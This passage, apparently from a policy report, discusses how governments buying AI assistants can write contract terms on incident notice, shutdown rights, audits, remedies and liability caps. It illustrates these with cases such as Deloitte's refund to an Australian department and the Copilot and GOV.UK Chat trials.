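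Three steps of 72 hours each add up to 216 hours, or nine days, even if every company meets its deadline. Staff work seven full days in that time and, at 25,000 questions a day, ask about 175,000 questions. If the fault spoils one answer in a thousand, they receive about 175 bad answers. If the contracts allow three business days at each step instead of 72 hours, the news takes 11 to 13 days to arrive.

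The ministry could require the reseller to give notice within 72 hours of when any company supplying part of the assistant first suspects an incident. The reseller would then be in breach before it knew of the incident, because it isn't told until day six. This would give the reseller a reason to press its suppliers for faster notice and give the ministry a claim for damages, but the ministry wouldn't learn of incidents sooner unless the contracts further up the supply chain also changed. The developer and the platform may well refuse to change them for an order of $1.8 million.

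Two other changes work better. First, the platform and reseller can promise to forward a notice within a few hours. They have little reason to refuse, since they don't need to investigate first. Second, the developer can notify the ministry and the platform at the same time.

| Arrangement | Latest the ministry hears if the developer uses its full 72 hours |
|---|---|
| Each company has 72 hours from its own discovery | 9 days |
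| Each company has three business days | 11 to 13 days |
| Reseller's clock starts with the developer's knowledge; other contracts unchanged | 9 days, but with a claim against the reseller |
| Platform and reseller forward within four hours each | 80 hours |
| Developer notifies the ministry directly | 72 hours |

The US Defense Department's cybersecurity clause already requires direct notice: a subcontractor must report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours and give the report number to the company that hired it. An importing ministry can put the same duty in the short letter it asks the developer to sign. If the developer won't sign, the ministry can still get whatever alerts the developer and platform send to all customers, provided its own security team is the registered contact on the account. Resellers often set up accounts under their own email address, so the alerts go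 to them instead of the ministry.

The word "discovery" also needs a definition. A company can argue that it discovered nothing until its lawyers finished their review, which may take weeks. The reporting period should start when any employee or contractor has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident.

### The report and the investigation

Suppliers will delay their first report if it has to explain everything. The March draft of the GSA clause dealt with this by asking for five things "to the extent known at the time": the nature and scope of the incident, the data it may have affected, the steps taken so far, the time needed for a full fix, and measures to prevent a repeat. For an AI system, the ministry should also ask for the model version, the prompts and answers that revealed the fault, an estimate of how often it occurs, and advice on what staff should stop doing until the supplier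 has fixed it. The advice to staff is the most urgent item, because a ward sister can act on "do not use it for dosage tables" without knowing the cause.

Short retention periods can leave investigators without the records they need. If a supplier deletes logs after 30 days and discovers an incident six weeks after it began, the logs from the first 12 days are gone. The March draft required contractors to preserve logs for at least 90 days from a security incident involving government data. But a supplier with a zero-retention agreement has no text of the questions and answers to preserve, so the ministry's own copy becomes the main evidence. Where the supplier does keep logs, the contract should let the ministry stop deletion with a written request.

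Under the Australian template, a buyer can demand a repair plan after a security incident, just as it can when a model change makes the service worse. The plan must cover the root cause, temporary workarounds, a timetable and a risk assessment. It counts as complete only when the buyer has checked the work and confirmed it in writing.

It may be impossible to identify the "root cause" of a language model's failure. The developer often can't explain why its model left out a warning as precisely as an engineer can point to a faulty line of code. But it can repeat the failing request, measure how often the fault appears, describe what it changed, and measure again. The contract should require those results, and the ministry should add the failing cases to its own acceptance tests to check the repair itself. The reseller can't do this work, so the developer's letter has to cover investigating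 incidents as well as giving notice of them.

### The right to switch the system off

Will reported that GSA's June draft allowed the government to suspend use until the contractor had dealt with performance issues. The final clause allows suspension at any time, which is better for the buyer because the government does not have to prove a fault first.

The Australian template requires a "circuit breaker" that can stop the system immediately, both on the buyer's instruction to the seller and through a control the buyer can operate itself. The buyer's own control matters outside business hours, when the reseller's help desk is closed. The seller must also stop the system on its own initiative as soon as it becomes aware of an incident or hazard.

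That last duty is unworkable if read literally. Every language model sometimes gives answers that could plausibly lead to harm, so a careful seller would have to stop every assistant soon after launch. The template also lists disruption to government services as a harm, so stopping the system could itself cause an incident. In practice, sellers will ignore the duty or interpret it narrowly, and the ministry won't know which. A better rule would require the seller to cut access without asking only when outsiders can reach ministry data, and to call the ministry's duty officer about everything else.

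Being able to turn off part of a system is often more useful than being able to stop all of it. If the assistant mistranslates leaflets but writes good letters, the ministry should be able to turn off only translation for everyone. It should also be able to turn off all functions for one department. The ministry should rehearse the shutdown procedure once a year, partly to check that someone still has the password.

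The contract should state whether the ministry must pay while the assistant is off. Under the Australian template, the buyer owes nothing while a security incident prevents it from using the service. If the ministry switches off an assistant because its summaries are dangerous, the seller may argue that no security incident has occurred and keep charging about $5,000 a day. The ministry should extend the payment rule to any suspension that follows an incident on its list.

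### From separate notices to a national record

When twelve ministries use the same model, a supplier may notify all of them of a fault, or it may notify only one while the other eleven keep using the model. A government can turn these notices into a national record if it appoints someone to collect them.

US cybersecurity rules show how contracts can require suppliers to report incidents to a central office. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security added two contract clauses, partly to improve contractors' incident reporting to the department (DHS, 2023). The Department of Defense (DoD) requires contractors that find certain banned telecommunications equipment to report it through a single website. The department's cyber crime centre then tells the contracting officer, who consults the office that uses the equipment about how to proceed. In October 2023, *Federal Acquisition Regulation*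 (DoD, GSA, and NASA, 2023) proposed rules on incident reporting and information sharing for federal contractors generally. All three measures concern security or banned equipment, and none covers harmful AI answers.

No government appears to use its contracts to build a national record of AI incidents. India's guidelines of November 2025 recommended a national AI incident database. The GovAI Coalition, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found had more than 150 member public agencies, lists a shared AI registry and a contract hub among its resources. It lists no shared log of incidents, which is a missed opportunity for a group of that size.

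A government that wanted to be first could start with a circular requiring a copy of every incident notice to go to one office. The digital or purchasing agency would be a sensible choice, because a cybersecurity centre would handle security breaches but have little use for reports of bad translations. The workload would be modest. If 40 ministries have three AI contracts each and every contract produces two notices a year, the office would receive 240 notices a year, or about five a week.

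The office can compare incident reports more easily if all suppliers use the same form. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The Australian template's definitions of incident and hazard closely follow the OECD's, so a government using that template could adopt the framework with little redrafting. The form should also include the developer's reference number for the fault, so that the office does not count the same fault more than once.

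Contracts also have to permit the sharing of incident reports, and some restrict it. Under GSA's March draft, the government could not disclose a contractor's confidential documentation unless the law specifically required it. The Australian template allows more sharing. It protects only the information that the parties list as confidential, and even that can go to other federal bodies that agree to keep it confidential, or to the public for accountability purposes. But the exception for federal bodies does not cover a state hospital using the same assistant. The simplest solution is a sentence in the contract stating that incident reports are never the supplier's confidential information, except for details that would help an attacker before the supplier has fixed the fault.

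The Australian template's optional clause on apprenticeships is a model for a shared incident record. The seller agrees that the government may put summary data on its apprentices into a central repository, which other agencies can consult when they evaluate the seller's bids. A drafter could easily adapt the clause to cover AI incidents. But suppliers may report fewer incidents if they lose marks for each one. American pilots send safety reports to a system run by NASA, largely because they might report less if the aviation regulator ran it. Buyers should therefore mark a supplier down for late or missing reports and for faults it left unrepaired, but not for the number of incidents it disclosed.

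Once a supplier has fixed a fault, the office could publish a short account of the incident without patients' details, so that a private hospital using the same model can check its own summaries. Publication can also reveal incidents that suppliers fail to report, because another ministry that reads about a fault may recognise it in its own system.

Most incidents involving private users would stay out of the record. The ministry can require its reseller to pass on any fault in the shared product, including one that a private clinic found first. The reseller's contract with that clinic may forbid this unless the reseller leaves out the clinic's name. If a free chatbot on a patient's phone tells her the wrong dose, no government contract requires anybody to report it.

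## Auditing suppliers and enforcing the contract

The health ministry's contract obliges its supplier to report incidents, delete old prompts and keep engineers away from patients' letters. Usually only the supplier knows whether it does these things. A contractual audit right lets the ministry check by inspecting the supplier's records, systems or premises. If it finds a breach, the ministry also needs remedies it can use in practice.

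### What a buyer can inspect

The default audit clause in the Digital Transformation Agency's template requires the seller to let the buyer, or anyone the buyer authorises in writing, enter premises where the seller performs the contract or holds official resources. The inspectors may copy records on security procedures, working practices, invoices, privacy compliance and any other matter the buyer considers relevant. The buyer must give reasonable notice, follow the site's security rules and, where appropriate, have its inspectors sign a confidentiality deed.

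If the ministry buys the assistant through a reseller, this right does not cover the cloud company's data centre, where the patients' letters are stored. Unless the cloud company has signed its own consent to inspections, the ministry needs a way to audit it without a visit.

In the template, a separate, optional clause covers records about the AI itself. If the buyer keeps it, the seller must hand over the listed documents on request. The list can include risk assessments, training data records, bias assessments, and documents on reliability and safety. A reseller will have few of these, so before signing, the ministry should settle which ones it can get.

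Requesting information from a supplier costs the buyer less than visiting. The template's reporting clause gives the seller ten business days to answer any request for information about the product, and requires evidence for the answers if the buyer asks. Optional wording requires regular reports, every three months unless the buyer chooses another interval, and lets the buyer publish them.

Two details of the Australian terms need changing. First, each side pays its own audit costs, and the seller reimburses the auditor's fee only if the audit reveals material overcharging. If the auditor finds that prompts went to an unapproved country, the ministry still pays the fee. The contract should make the supplier pay whenever an audit reveals any material breach. Second, Mallesons points out that under Australia's separate clauses for consultants and other service companies that use AI, the duty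 to provide records on request lasts only while the supplier is using AI to deliver the service. Errors often surface after the job is over, so the duty should continue for several years.

The GSA clause relies more on the contractor's own paperwork about its subcontractors than on visits, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The contractor must also give the agency an administrative audit trail through a documented software connection. Zava notes that the required summary covers access by human reviewers, if the system records it, and that the clause calls the summary "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A log the health ministry can download any day would be more useful to it than an annual inspection, provided someone reads the log.

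### What developers offer instead of an audit

A developer with hundreds of thousands of business customers won't let each of them inspect its offices. It usually offers them all the same documents instead.

| Subject | What the ministry would like to see | What a developer usually offers | What the ministry still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to prompts | The access log for its own account | SOC 2 report on access controls | Whether anyone opened its files |
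| Security | Its own attack test | Summary of a test by an outside firm | Details of the flaws |
| Quality | Results on its own letters | Published benchmark scores | How the model does on its letters |
| Subcontractors | Signed flow-down clauses | A public list of companies | What those companies agreed to |
| Management of AI risks | Risk assessments and decisions | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | What the certifier criticised |

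A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's report on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A ministry worried about patients' records should therefore check that the report covers confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The ministry should ask for a Type 2 report and read the list of tests, which records failures that the company's website may not mention.

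The audit report may show that the developer promptly closes the accounts of employees who leave, but it will not show whether the model drops warnings from summaries or what the developer trained it on. Many reports also exclude the cloud company whose servers the developer rents, and their conclusions depend on customers doing certain things themselves, such as closing the accounts of their own departing staff. A ministry that neglects those tasks may get much less protection than the report describes.

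Accountants test samples, too. If support staff open customers' files without approval in 2% of cases, an accountant who checks 25 cases has only about a 40% chance of seeing any violation.

For the ISO/IEC 42001 management certificate, the certifier checks, for instance, that the company has and follows a process for assessing how its systems affect people, but does not redo the assessments. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller check each year. The certificate itself contains little detail, so the ministry should ask for the statement of applicability, in which the company goes through the standard's 38 listed controls and justifies any it has left out. A developer might share this only under a confidentiality agreement.

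These documents are good enough for routine assurance about security. The ministry can accept them if the contract also gives it a right to audit after a serious incident, a SOC 2 report that finds failings, or a lapsed certificate. Developers will accept this more readily than a right to audit at any time. Banks have already gone further, because EU rules in force since January 2025 require them to secure audit rights from technology companies that support their critical functions. Some European banks and insurers send joint teams to audit the big cloud companies. Ten ministries that use the same assistant could do the same, and the supplier would host only one visit.

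### Seven remedies

If an audit confirms a breach, the ministry can choose from a range of remedies. The severe ones require more evidence, except for suspension.

| Remedy | Evidence | Time | Effect at the health ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | Examples of the fault | Days for a plan, weeks for the repair | Supplier spends time on the fault |
| Service credit | A measurement below the agreed level | Next invoice | $15,000 a month, at 10% |
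| Withheld payment | A contractual ground, in writing | Immediate, if the ministry hasn't paid yet | Up to $150,000 a month |
| Agreed damages | That a listed event happened | Weeks | The sum in the contract |
| Suspension | None, under the GSA clause | Minutes | Staff lose the tool |
| Termination for fault | A record of serious breach, usually with a missed chance to repair it | Months | Ministry has to switch products |
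| Exclusion from future tenders | Proof of serious or persistent failure, after hearing the supplier | Months | Supplier loses later orders |

Most faults should end with a correction plan. The Open Contracting Partnership sensibly advises buyers to treat a contract as a tool for building trust and warns that even the strictest one "is not a failsafe". But buyers on friendly terms with their suppliers tend to keep poor records. The contract manager should confirm every fault and deadline by email, even when a phone call has solved the problem, because the ministry may need to show a pattern of faults a year later.

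A service credit is an automatic price cut when the product misses an agreed service level. The ministry pays $150,000 a month, so a 10% credit is worth $15,000. If the reseller keeps 15% of the price, or $22,500, the credit takes two-thirds of its monthly margin. The developer, which built the model and could fix it, loses nothing unless its contract with the reseller includes a matching credit. Cloud companies' standard terms often make credits the customer's only remedy for poor service. The ministry should delete that term, or it may lose its right to terminate the contract over poor service.

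A ministry can withhold only money it has not yet paid. Suppliers like to bill a year's subscription in advance, and a ministry that agrees gives up its most convenient remedy. It should pay monthly, after the service, and could hold back 20% of each invoice until the assistant passes its quarterly test. The ministry would then be holding back $90,000 each quarter. The template has a clause on the buyer's right to defer payment, and the ministry should make sure its version lists a failed test as a ground for doing so.

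Agreed damages are useful when the loss from a breach is hard to prove. If the reseller reports a leak two days late, the ministry would struggle to show what the delay cost. The contract can set a sum in advance, for example $5,000 for each day of delay, or about a day's fee. English courts refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest, and other legal systems have similar limits, so officials should keep a record of how they arrived at the figure.

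Suspension is the fastest remedy. An importing ministry should ask for the right to suspend use "at any time" without having to show a fault, a right that Will found in the final GSA clause.

Suppliers fear exclusion from later tenders more than a credit, since a reseller may depend on government work. The template requires each seller to warrant that it has not significantly defaulted on a contract with any federal agency, so one agency's recorded finding of default can count against the seller at another. But exclusion applies only to the company that signed the contract. If the health ministry excludes its reseller, another firm can offer the same model a month later, and the ministry has to rely on its acceptance tests to keep a bad model out.

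### Liability limits

Damages can exceed all of these sums, but contracts limit them. Unless the buyer enters another figure, the Australian template caps each side's liability at three times the total price, which comes to $5.4 million for one year of the health ministry's assistant. It also excludes claims for damage to reputation. Neither the cap nor the exclusion applies to injury, infringement of intellectual property, or breaches of confidentiality, security, data or privacy duties. Developers' own terms commonly set a much lower cap of about one year's fees.

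Suppose a leak exposes the records of 300,000 patients, and the ministry spends $15 on each to notify and help them, or $4.5 million in total. Under a cap of one year's fees, the ministry recovers at most $1.8 million and bears the other $2.7 million. A National Law Review article on AI contracts suggests a compromise, a "supercap" that multiplies the general cap for particular harms such as data breaches. A supercap of three times the annual fee would cover this leak.

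These remedies work only if the supplier can pay. A small reseller with $300,000 in the bank can't pay $4.5 million even if the contract requires it, so the ministry should check the reseller's insurance, including whether the policy covers faults in AI products. In 2024 the Los Angeles school district switched off a chatbot for students after its supplier, a start-up called AllHere, collapsed. The district had by then paid about $3 million, and it had little hope of getting service credits from a company with no staff. Prosecutors later charged the founder with defrauding investors.

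### The Deloitte refund

The best-documented case of a government recovering money over AI involves a consultant's report. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte to check whether the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers worked as intended. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. According to Newsday, it ran to 237 pages and included an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to nonexistent research papers. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed the errors and told the media.

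The department's letters, released under freedom of information law, show how the remedy worked. On 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report, the department received a journalist's questions and asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day. On 8 September it demanded that Deloitte refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, on the grounds that the payment had been for a report of professional quality and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte sent a corrected version on 26 September and stood by its findings. The refund came to about 22% of a contract that CFO Dive put at roughly A$440,000.

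Several things made this easy. Anyone could check the evidence, and one author confirmed that two books attributed to her did not exist. The department could tie the fault to a single instalment. Deloitte is a local firm that wants more government work, and the press was watching. A ministry whose AI assistant makes mistakes in 8% of letters instead of 5% has none of these advantages, though its reseller may be a local firm.

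The case also shows how little the department could see of Deloitte's AI use. It had approved particular AI tools for analysing computer code and hosted them itself, so it could have audited that use thoroughly and found nothing wrong. The problem came from another use, which Deloitte described to the Department of Finance as summarising a legal case and completing and formatting citations. The employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI was the cause. Because it had paid before anyone checked the footnotes, it had to ask for a refund instead of withholding payment. It would have been in a much stronger position if someone had spent an hour looking up 20 of the references in July.

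### Terminating and switching

Terminating for fault is slow because the ministry has to prove the fault and usually has to let the supplier fix it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft of the GSA clause required written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the government would also have had to disclose enough for the contractor to fix the alleged fault, which is awkward for a buyer with secret test cases. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, objected that undisclosed evaluation methods make contracts unstable and deter small firms. The ministry can meet the supplier's need for detail and its own need for secrecy by handing over a dozen failed cases, which it then retires, and keeping the rest secret for the retest.

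If the supplier disputes the termination, the argument can last for years. In 2009 Indiana cancelled a contract with IBM worth more than $1 billion because it was unhappy with how the company had automated the state's welfare applications. Each sued the other, and Indiana's supreme court did not uphold the state's $78 million award until 2019. A right to terminate for convenience, which lets the buyer leave without proving fault, avoids most of this. The template includes one, and it also lets the buyer reduce the order. Cutting 5,000 licences to 1,000 would cost the reseller $120,000 a month, while the ministry staff who need the tool most would keep it.

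Switching costs the ministry money even when the old supplier does nothing to obstruct it. With some rough assumptions, the bill looks like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | One hour for each of 5,000 staff, at $40 | $200,000 |
| Overlap | Both products for one month | $150,000 |
| New tender and connections to other systems | Officials' and engineers' time | $100,000 |
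| Acceptance tests | 1,800 cases, two markers | $12,000 |
| Total | | $462,000 |

The ministry would have to collect the 10% service credit for 31 months to cover that sum. The supplier can do the same calculation, so it will know that a manager who threatens to leave over a $15,000 problem is probably bluffing.

After termination for cause, the GSA clause makes the contractor pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The clause probably doesn't cover the costs of starting to use a new product, which make up most of the table. The limit would be $450,000 if the health ministry's order covered one year, which looks close to the table's total, and $1.35 million if it covered three. For a unit of 20 people that bought its own licences for a year, it would be $1,800. A ministry that wants help with retraining or overlap has to ask for it separately.

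Good exit terms make a buyer's threat to leave more believable. Under an optional clause in the template, cloud subscriptions run for a fixed term without automatic renewal, and only the buyer can extend them. The seller also needs the buyer's consent before a change of control, and the buyer can terminate if it objects to the new owner. This matters to a ministry whose local reseller is a likely acquisition target for a foreign company. An escrow clause, under which a third party holds the supplier's source code in case the supplier fails, might save the reseller's own software but won't cover the developer's model.

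When the contract ends, the ministry wants proof that its data has been deleted. The GSA clause requires contractors to delete "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" along with copies and backups, and to document the deletion in writing. Zava suggests asking for the format of the deletion record before signing, which would show whether the supplier has considered anything beyond uploaded files.

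The law firm Allens (2025) advises buyers to keep enough redundancy that an AI system cannot become a single point of failure. For a letter-drafting assistant, this can mean just keeping the old letter templates and a small paid account with the second-choice product. An account for twenty users would cost $7,200 a year at the same price.

### Why buyers hesitate

Developers' standard terms usually choose the law and courts of their home state. If the health ministry wins at home against a developer with no local assets, it still has to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad, because more than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention on enforcing them, but even a small international arbitration can cost more than $100,000, which is too much to spend on recovering a $15,000 credit. The remedies that work against a foreign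 company are mostly those the ministry can apply itself, such as withholding payment, suspending the contract or declining to renew it.

A ministry may have too few contract managers to do this work. Suppose an official works 1,700 hours a year and manages 13 contracts, which leaves about 130 hours for each. Marking 100 letters a month takes 100 hours a year, two comparisons of old and new model versions take another 72, and reading notices, reports and invoices might take 120. That is almost 300 hours, more than twice what the official has. At $40 an hour, the work would cost under $12,000, which the ministry could easily afford from a $1.8 million budget, but finding someone to do it is harder. In a 2023 survey by Britain's National Audit Office, 70% of the government bodies that responded described skills as a barrier to adopting AI.

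After a year, 5,000 people organise their working day around the assistant. A minister has probably announced it, and ending it would mean admitting a mistake and upsetting the nurses. Officials are therefore tempted to dismiss each failure as an early problem that will pass. They can make the decision less personal by agreeing at the start which failures will reopen the tender, for example three failed quarterly tests in two years.

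Politics can also lead a government to drop a supplier. In early 2026 the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the order to the Defense Department's dispute with the company over "all lawful purposes". Anthropic challenged the order in court. The dispute was about terms of use, not test results. The case is also a poor guide for importing governments, because Washington had several other American developers to choose from and could damage Anthropic's reputation with private customers. If a ministry with one supplier and no tested alternative had issued such an order, it would mostly have harmed its own staff.

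### Audit offices

National audit offices can put pressure on both buyers and suppliers, but so far they have mainly examined how agencies govern their AI and have published little on whether buyers enforce their contracts. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported that the tax office had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of the AI models it was using. The tax office had set itself this requirement and had plenty of specialists, so a small ministry buying through a reseller may well do worse. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed AI purchases at four agencies and in January 2026 recommended that they systematically collect the lessons from them.

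An auditor could ask a ministry for the last three test results, the credits it claimed and the incident notices it received. If the assistant failed two tests and the ministry claimed nothing, the auditor has a finding that needs no technical knowledge, and a parliamentary committee can raise it with the minister. The auditor may also need access to the supplier. The Australian template lists the Auditor-General among the people the seller must admit. A government that copies the clause should name its own audit office instead, because that office's statutory powers may not reach a private company abroad.

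## What AI contracts and deployments have delivered so far

An audit office can demand a ministry's test results, but researchers usually have to rely on what governments publish. Researchers have read several hundred signed AI contracts, most of them American, and a few governments have released evaluations of the AI models they tried.

### What the signed contracts contain

Kim and Kesari (2026) provide the most detailed count in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists. They sorted the 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah by subject.

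| Subject | Examples | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | Who pays if a third party sues; events outside anyone's control | 77% | 2,900 |
| Transparency | Audit rights, reporting duties | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity | Encryption, notice of breaches, access controls | 3.0% | 113 |
| Fairness and accountability | Non-discrimination, bias testing | 2.4% | 90 |

The memo does not list the headings that cover the remaining 12%.

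The 77% share of boilerplate is less alarming than it looks, because every contract needs clauses on payment, disputes and liability. If a ministry added all ten provisions of the GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement to a contract with 50 such clauses, 83% of the contract would still be boilerplate.

The small numbers of provisions on fairness and cybersecurity are more worrying. The 215 contracts contained only about 90 provisions on fairness, so at least 120 contracts had none. By the same reasoning, at least 100 had no provision on cybersecurity, the category that includes notice of breaches. The true figures are probably higher, since some contracts will have had several such provisions. However, a state's general terms or laws may fill some of the gaps.

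The count has other limits. The memo's opening refers to "thousands" of contracts, but the percentages come from 215. Kim and Kesari identified more than 1,000 AI contracts in the three states. They do not explain how they chose the 215, when the agencies signed them or how they sorted the provisions. The three states are not a representative sample of all 50. The count also gives a vague promise of fairness the same weight as a clause with a test and a deadline.

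A second set of contracts shows how long weak terms can last. In 2023 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, collected 621 state AI contracts. According to Kim and Kesari, the median contract was worth about $1 million and the average one ran for seven years. Anthropic retired a version of Claude Sonnet in November 2026 after 14 months, so a seven-year contract could span six successive models with that lifespan. More than four in five of the contracts came through NASPO ValuePoint, a programme in which one state negotiates terms and others join, so one poor negotiation can leave dozens of governments without a bias test.

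Kim and Kesari's main cautionary example is MiDAS, Michigan's automated system for unemployment benefits. Between 2013 and 2015 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud (they give more than 34,000 in one place and 40,000 in another). Neither the original contract nor the one for its replacement had meaningful terms on bias testing or independent performance audits. Kim and Kesari argue that such terms could have exposed the system's 93% false-positive rate in time. A test probably would have found it, since at that rate about 28 of every 30 people accused were innocent, and a clerk could have discovered the problem in a day by checking 30 files. But the agency did not make even that check, which it could have done without a contract term requiring it.

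In an abstract published by the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), Giulia Cusenza describes a systematic analysis of whether publicly available state contracts are adequate, covering access to data, intellectual property, acceptance testing, security and the involvement of affected people. She found that the contracts often failed to address the particular risks of AI, and called procurement "a blunt regulatory instrument". She blames limited bargaining power, suppliers' better information and agencies' heavy reliance on generic templates. The templates are the easiest of these to fix, since a central agency needs to rewrite each one only once.

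The two studies' findings agree, but both draw on American state contracts, so their samples may overlap. Neither provides much evidence about the newest clauses. The GovAI Coalition, which Kim and Kesari report has grown to more than 3,000 members in 900 agencies, formed in late 2023, so earlier contracts could not have used its vendor agreement.

The closest research outside the United States is *It's Just a Wild, Wild West* (Hudig, Kallina and Singh, 2026), which is based on interviews with buyers, suppliers and procurement experts in the UK and the EU. Its abstract, reproduced in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, describes six promising ways for buyers to influence public sector AI. Interviews can show how a good buyer works, but not how many contracts contain a test.

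The best data on AI contracts come from the United States, which produces the models that other countries import. An American state can sue most of its suppliers at home, while a Kenyan ministry usually can't, which suggests that importing governments have signed weaker terms. But many importing governments buy centrally and have national templates, which suggests stronger terms. No count of the terms in their contracts appears to exist.

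Reviewing British AI contracts would not be expensive. Britain already publishes the text of many contracts on its Contracts Finder website. If two people each spent three hours on each of 200 AI contracts, the review would take 1,200 hours and cost $48,000 at $40 an hour. They could also record what the American count left out, such as whether each test has a pass mark and each notice has a deadline.

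### The UN Working Group's finding

In 2025 a panel of UN experts similarly concluded that states worldwide largely buy and deploy AI "without adequate safeguards", such as assessing its effects on human rights beforehand (executive summary quoted in Sanchez-Graells, 2025, *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*).

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' full report, *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), describes states as poorly informed about the AI they use and buyers as having little time to question vendors' claims. Public bodies have mostly analysed harm after it happened.

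The experts based this on more than 75 written submissions from states, companies, civil society groups and academics, along with interviews and consultations. They did not sample contracts or count how many states carry out assessments, so "largely" is their informed judgement. The submissions were voluntary, and civil society groups that write to a UN panel are more likely to have seen harm than success. The report also deals mainly with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as scoring benefit claims, and covers chat assistants much less.

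In Nigeria, a register for Covid-19 cash payments used automated criteria, such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account, that may have excluded some poor people. The Netherlands began a public register of government algorithms in 2022, after a court stopped a system for detecting benefit fraud.

Denmark's example is closest to the position of an importing government. In 2022 the Danish data protection authority suspended Google's laptops and office software in the schools of one municipality, Helsingør, because pupils' personal data might go to Google, a risk the municipality had not dealt with when it bought the products. In 2024 the authority ordered 53 municipalities to bring such transfers into line with the law, and they then obtained changed terms from Google. A single town would have struggled to get the same result without a regulator that could stop the product and dozens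 of other customers with the same problem.

The Working Group also cites as good practice Chile's standard tender language, which calls for suppliers to measure how fairly their models treat different groups, analyse bias and propose extra data protection. The report does not examine what suppliers delivered in any purchase.

Sanchez-Graells concludes from the report that governments are building up a stock of systems that nobody has properly checked, and argues that they should slow down until they have the skills and the rules. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* supports him on skills, describing agencies that buy ready-made AI without the expertise to vet suppliers' claims. But it also describes cautious approvals that delay even low-risk projects. Delay also carries safety risks. The Open Contracting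 Partnership (2025) found public servants using AI tools that their agencies had never formally bought, and Johnson and colleagues found much the same in American cities. A ministry that postpones its purchase for two years may end up with more unchecked AI, because staff will use other tools in the meantime.

### Copilot in Australia and Britain

Most public case histories come from Britain and Australia, largely because they publish evaluations and answer freedom of information requests. Both tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which then ran on OpenAI's models.

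The Digital Transformation Agency coordinated Australia's trial from January to June 2024. More than 7,600 staff in about 60 agencies got licences, which the government could order under its existing agreement with Microsoft without a new tender. In the evaluation the agency published that October, participants estimated they saved up to an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches. Only about a third used the assistant daily.

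None of Australia's AI contract terms applied to the Copilot trial, because the agency published its first model clauses nine months after the trial ended. The Microsoft agreement and general rules on government data governed it instead. The evaluation set no minimum standard for Microsoft to meet. The evaluators warned that Copilot could bring up sensitive files if an agency had set its access permissions too loosely, a problem no supplier clause could have fixed.

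The safeguards the agency now describes in its transparency statement are sensible, but they apply to its staff and don't oblige Microsoft to do anything. Staff must complete training before they use Copilot, accept a policy on AI tools and check Copilot's output. The agency also keeps an internal register of AI uses, each with a named executive responsible for it.

A smaller Australian test gives firmer evidence, because people scored the output without knowing who had written it. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the companies regulator, tested with Amazon whether an open-weight model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Staff and the model summarised the same five documents. The assessors gave the staff summaries 81% of the available marks and those of the model, Meta's Llama 2, 47%. Models have improved greatly since then, so the score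 does not show how well a model bought today would perform. The method is still good, because the regulator compared the model with its own staff, on its own documents and with blind marking, before it spent much money. The results became public after a Senate committee asked for them.

In the last three months of 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants used Copilot. The Government Digital Service reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on participants' own estimates. The Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 licences, also watched people do set tasks. Those with Copilot wrote summaries and emails faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less well. About a fifth of the users who answered a survey had noticed invented material. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

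The British government therefore had two assessments of one product, and the more careful one was less favourable. The difference may not have mattered much to buyers because the product is so cheap. A $30 monthly licence pays for itself if it saves someone earning $40 an hour 45 minutes a month. Almost any assistant saves that much time, so a ministry that judges the product on time saved will approve it without learning whether its summaries are safe.

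Neither British report describes terms requiring Microsoft to report incidents or pass a test before being paid. Departments also don't share lessons well. According to Sanchez-Graells' account of a 2025 report by parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the British government had no systematic way to learn from pilots and few examples of AI that worked at scale.

### GOV.UK Chat

Britain used a foreign model differently for its public website, GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service built its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which searches the site's pages and sends the relevant passages over a direct connection to a model, initially OpenAI's. The developer supplies the model, while the government controls the instructions, the source material and the tests.

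The team tried the chatbot with about 1,000 people and published the results in January 2024. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the team judged that they were not accurate enough for an official site. Some users had also trusted wrong answers because they appeared under the government's name. So the team kept the chatbot off the main site and, in November 2024, opened another pilot to up to 15,000 business users.

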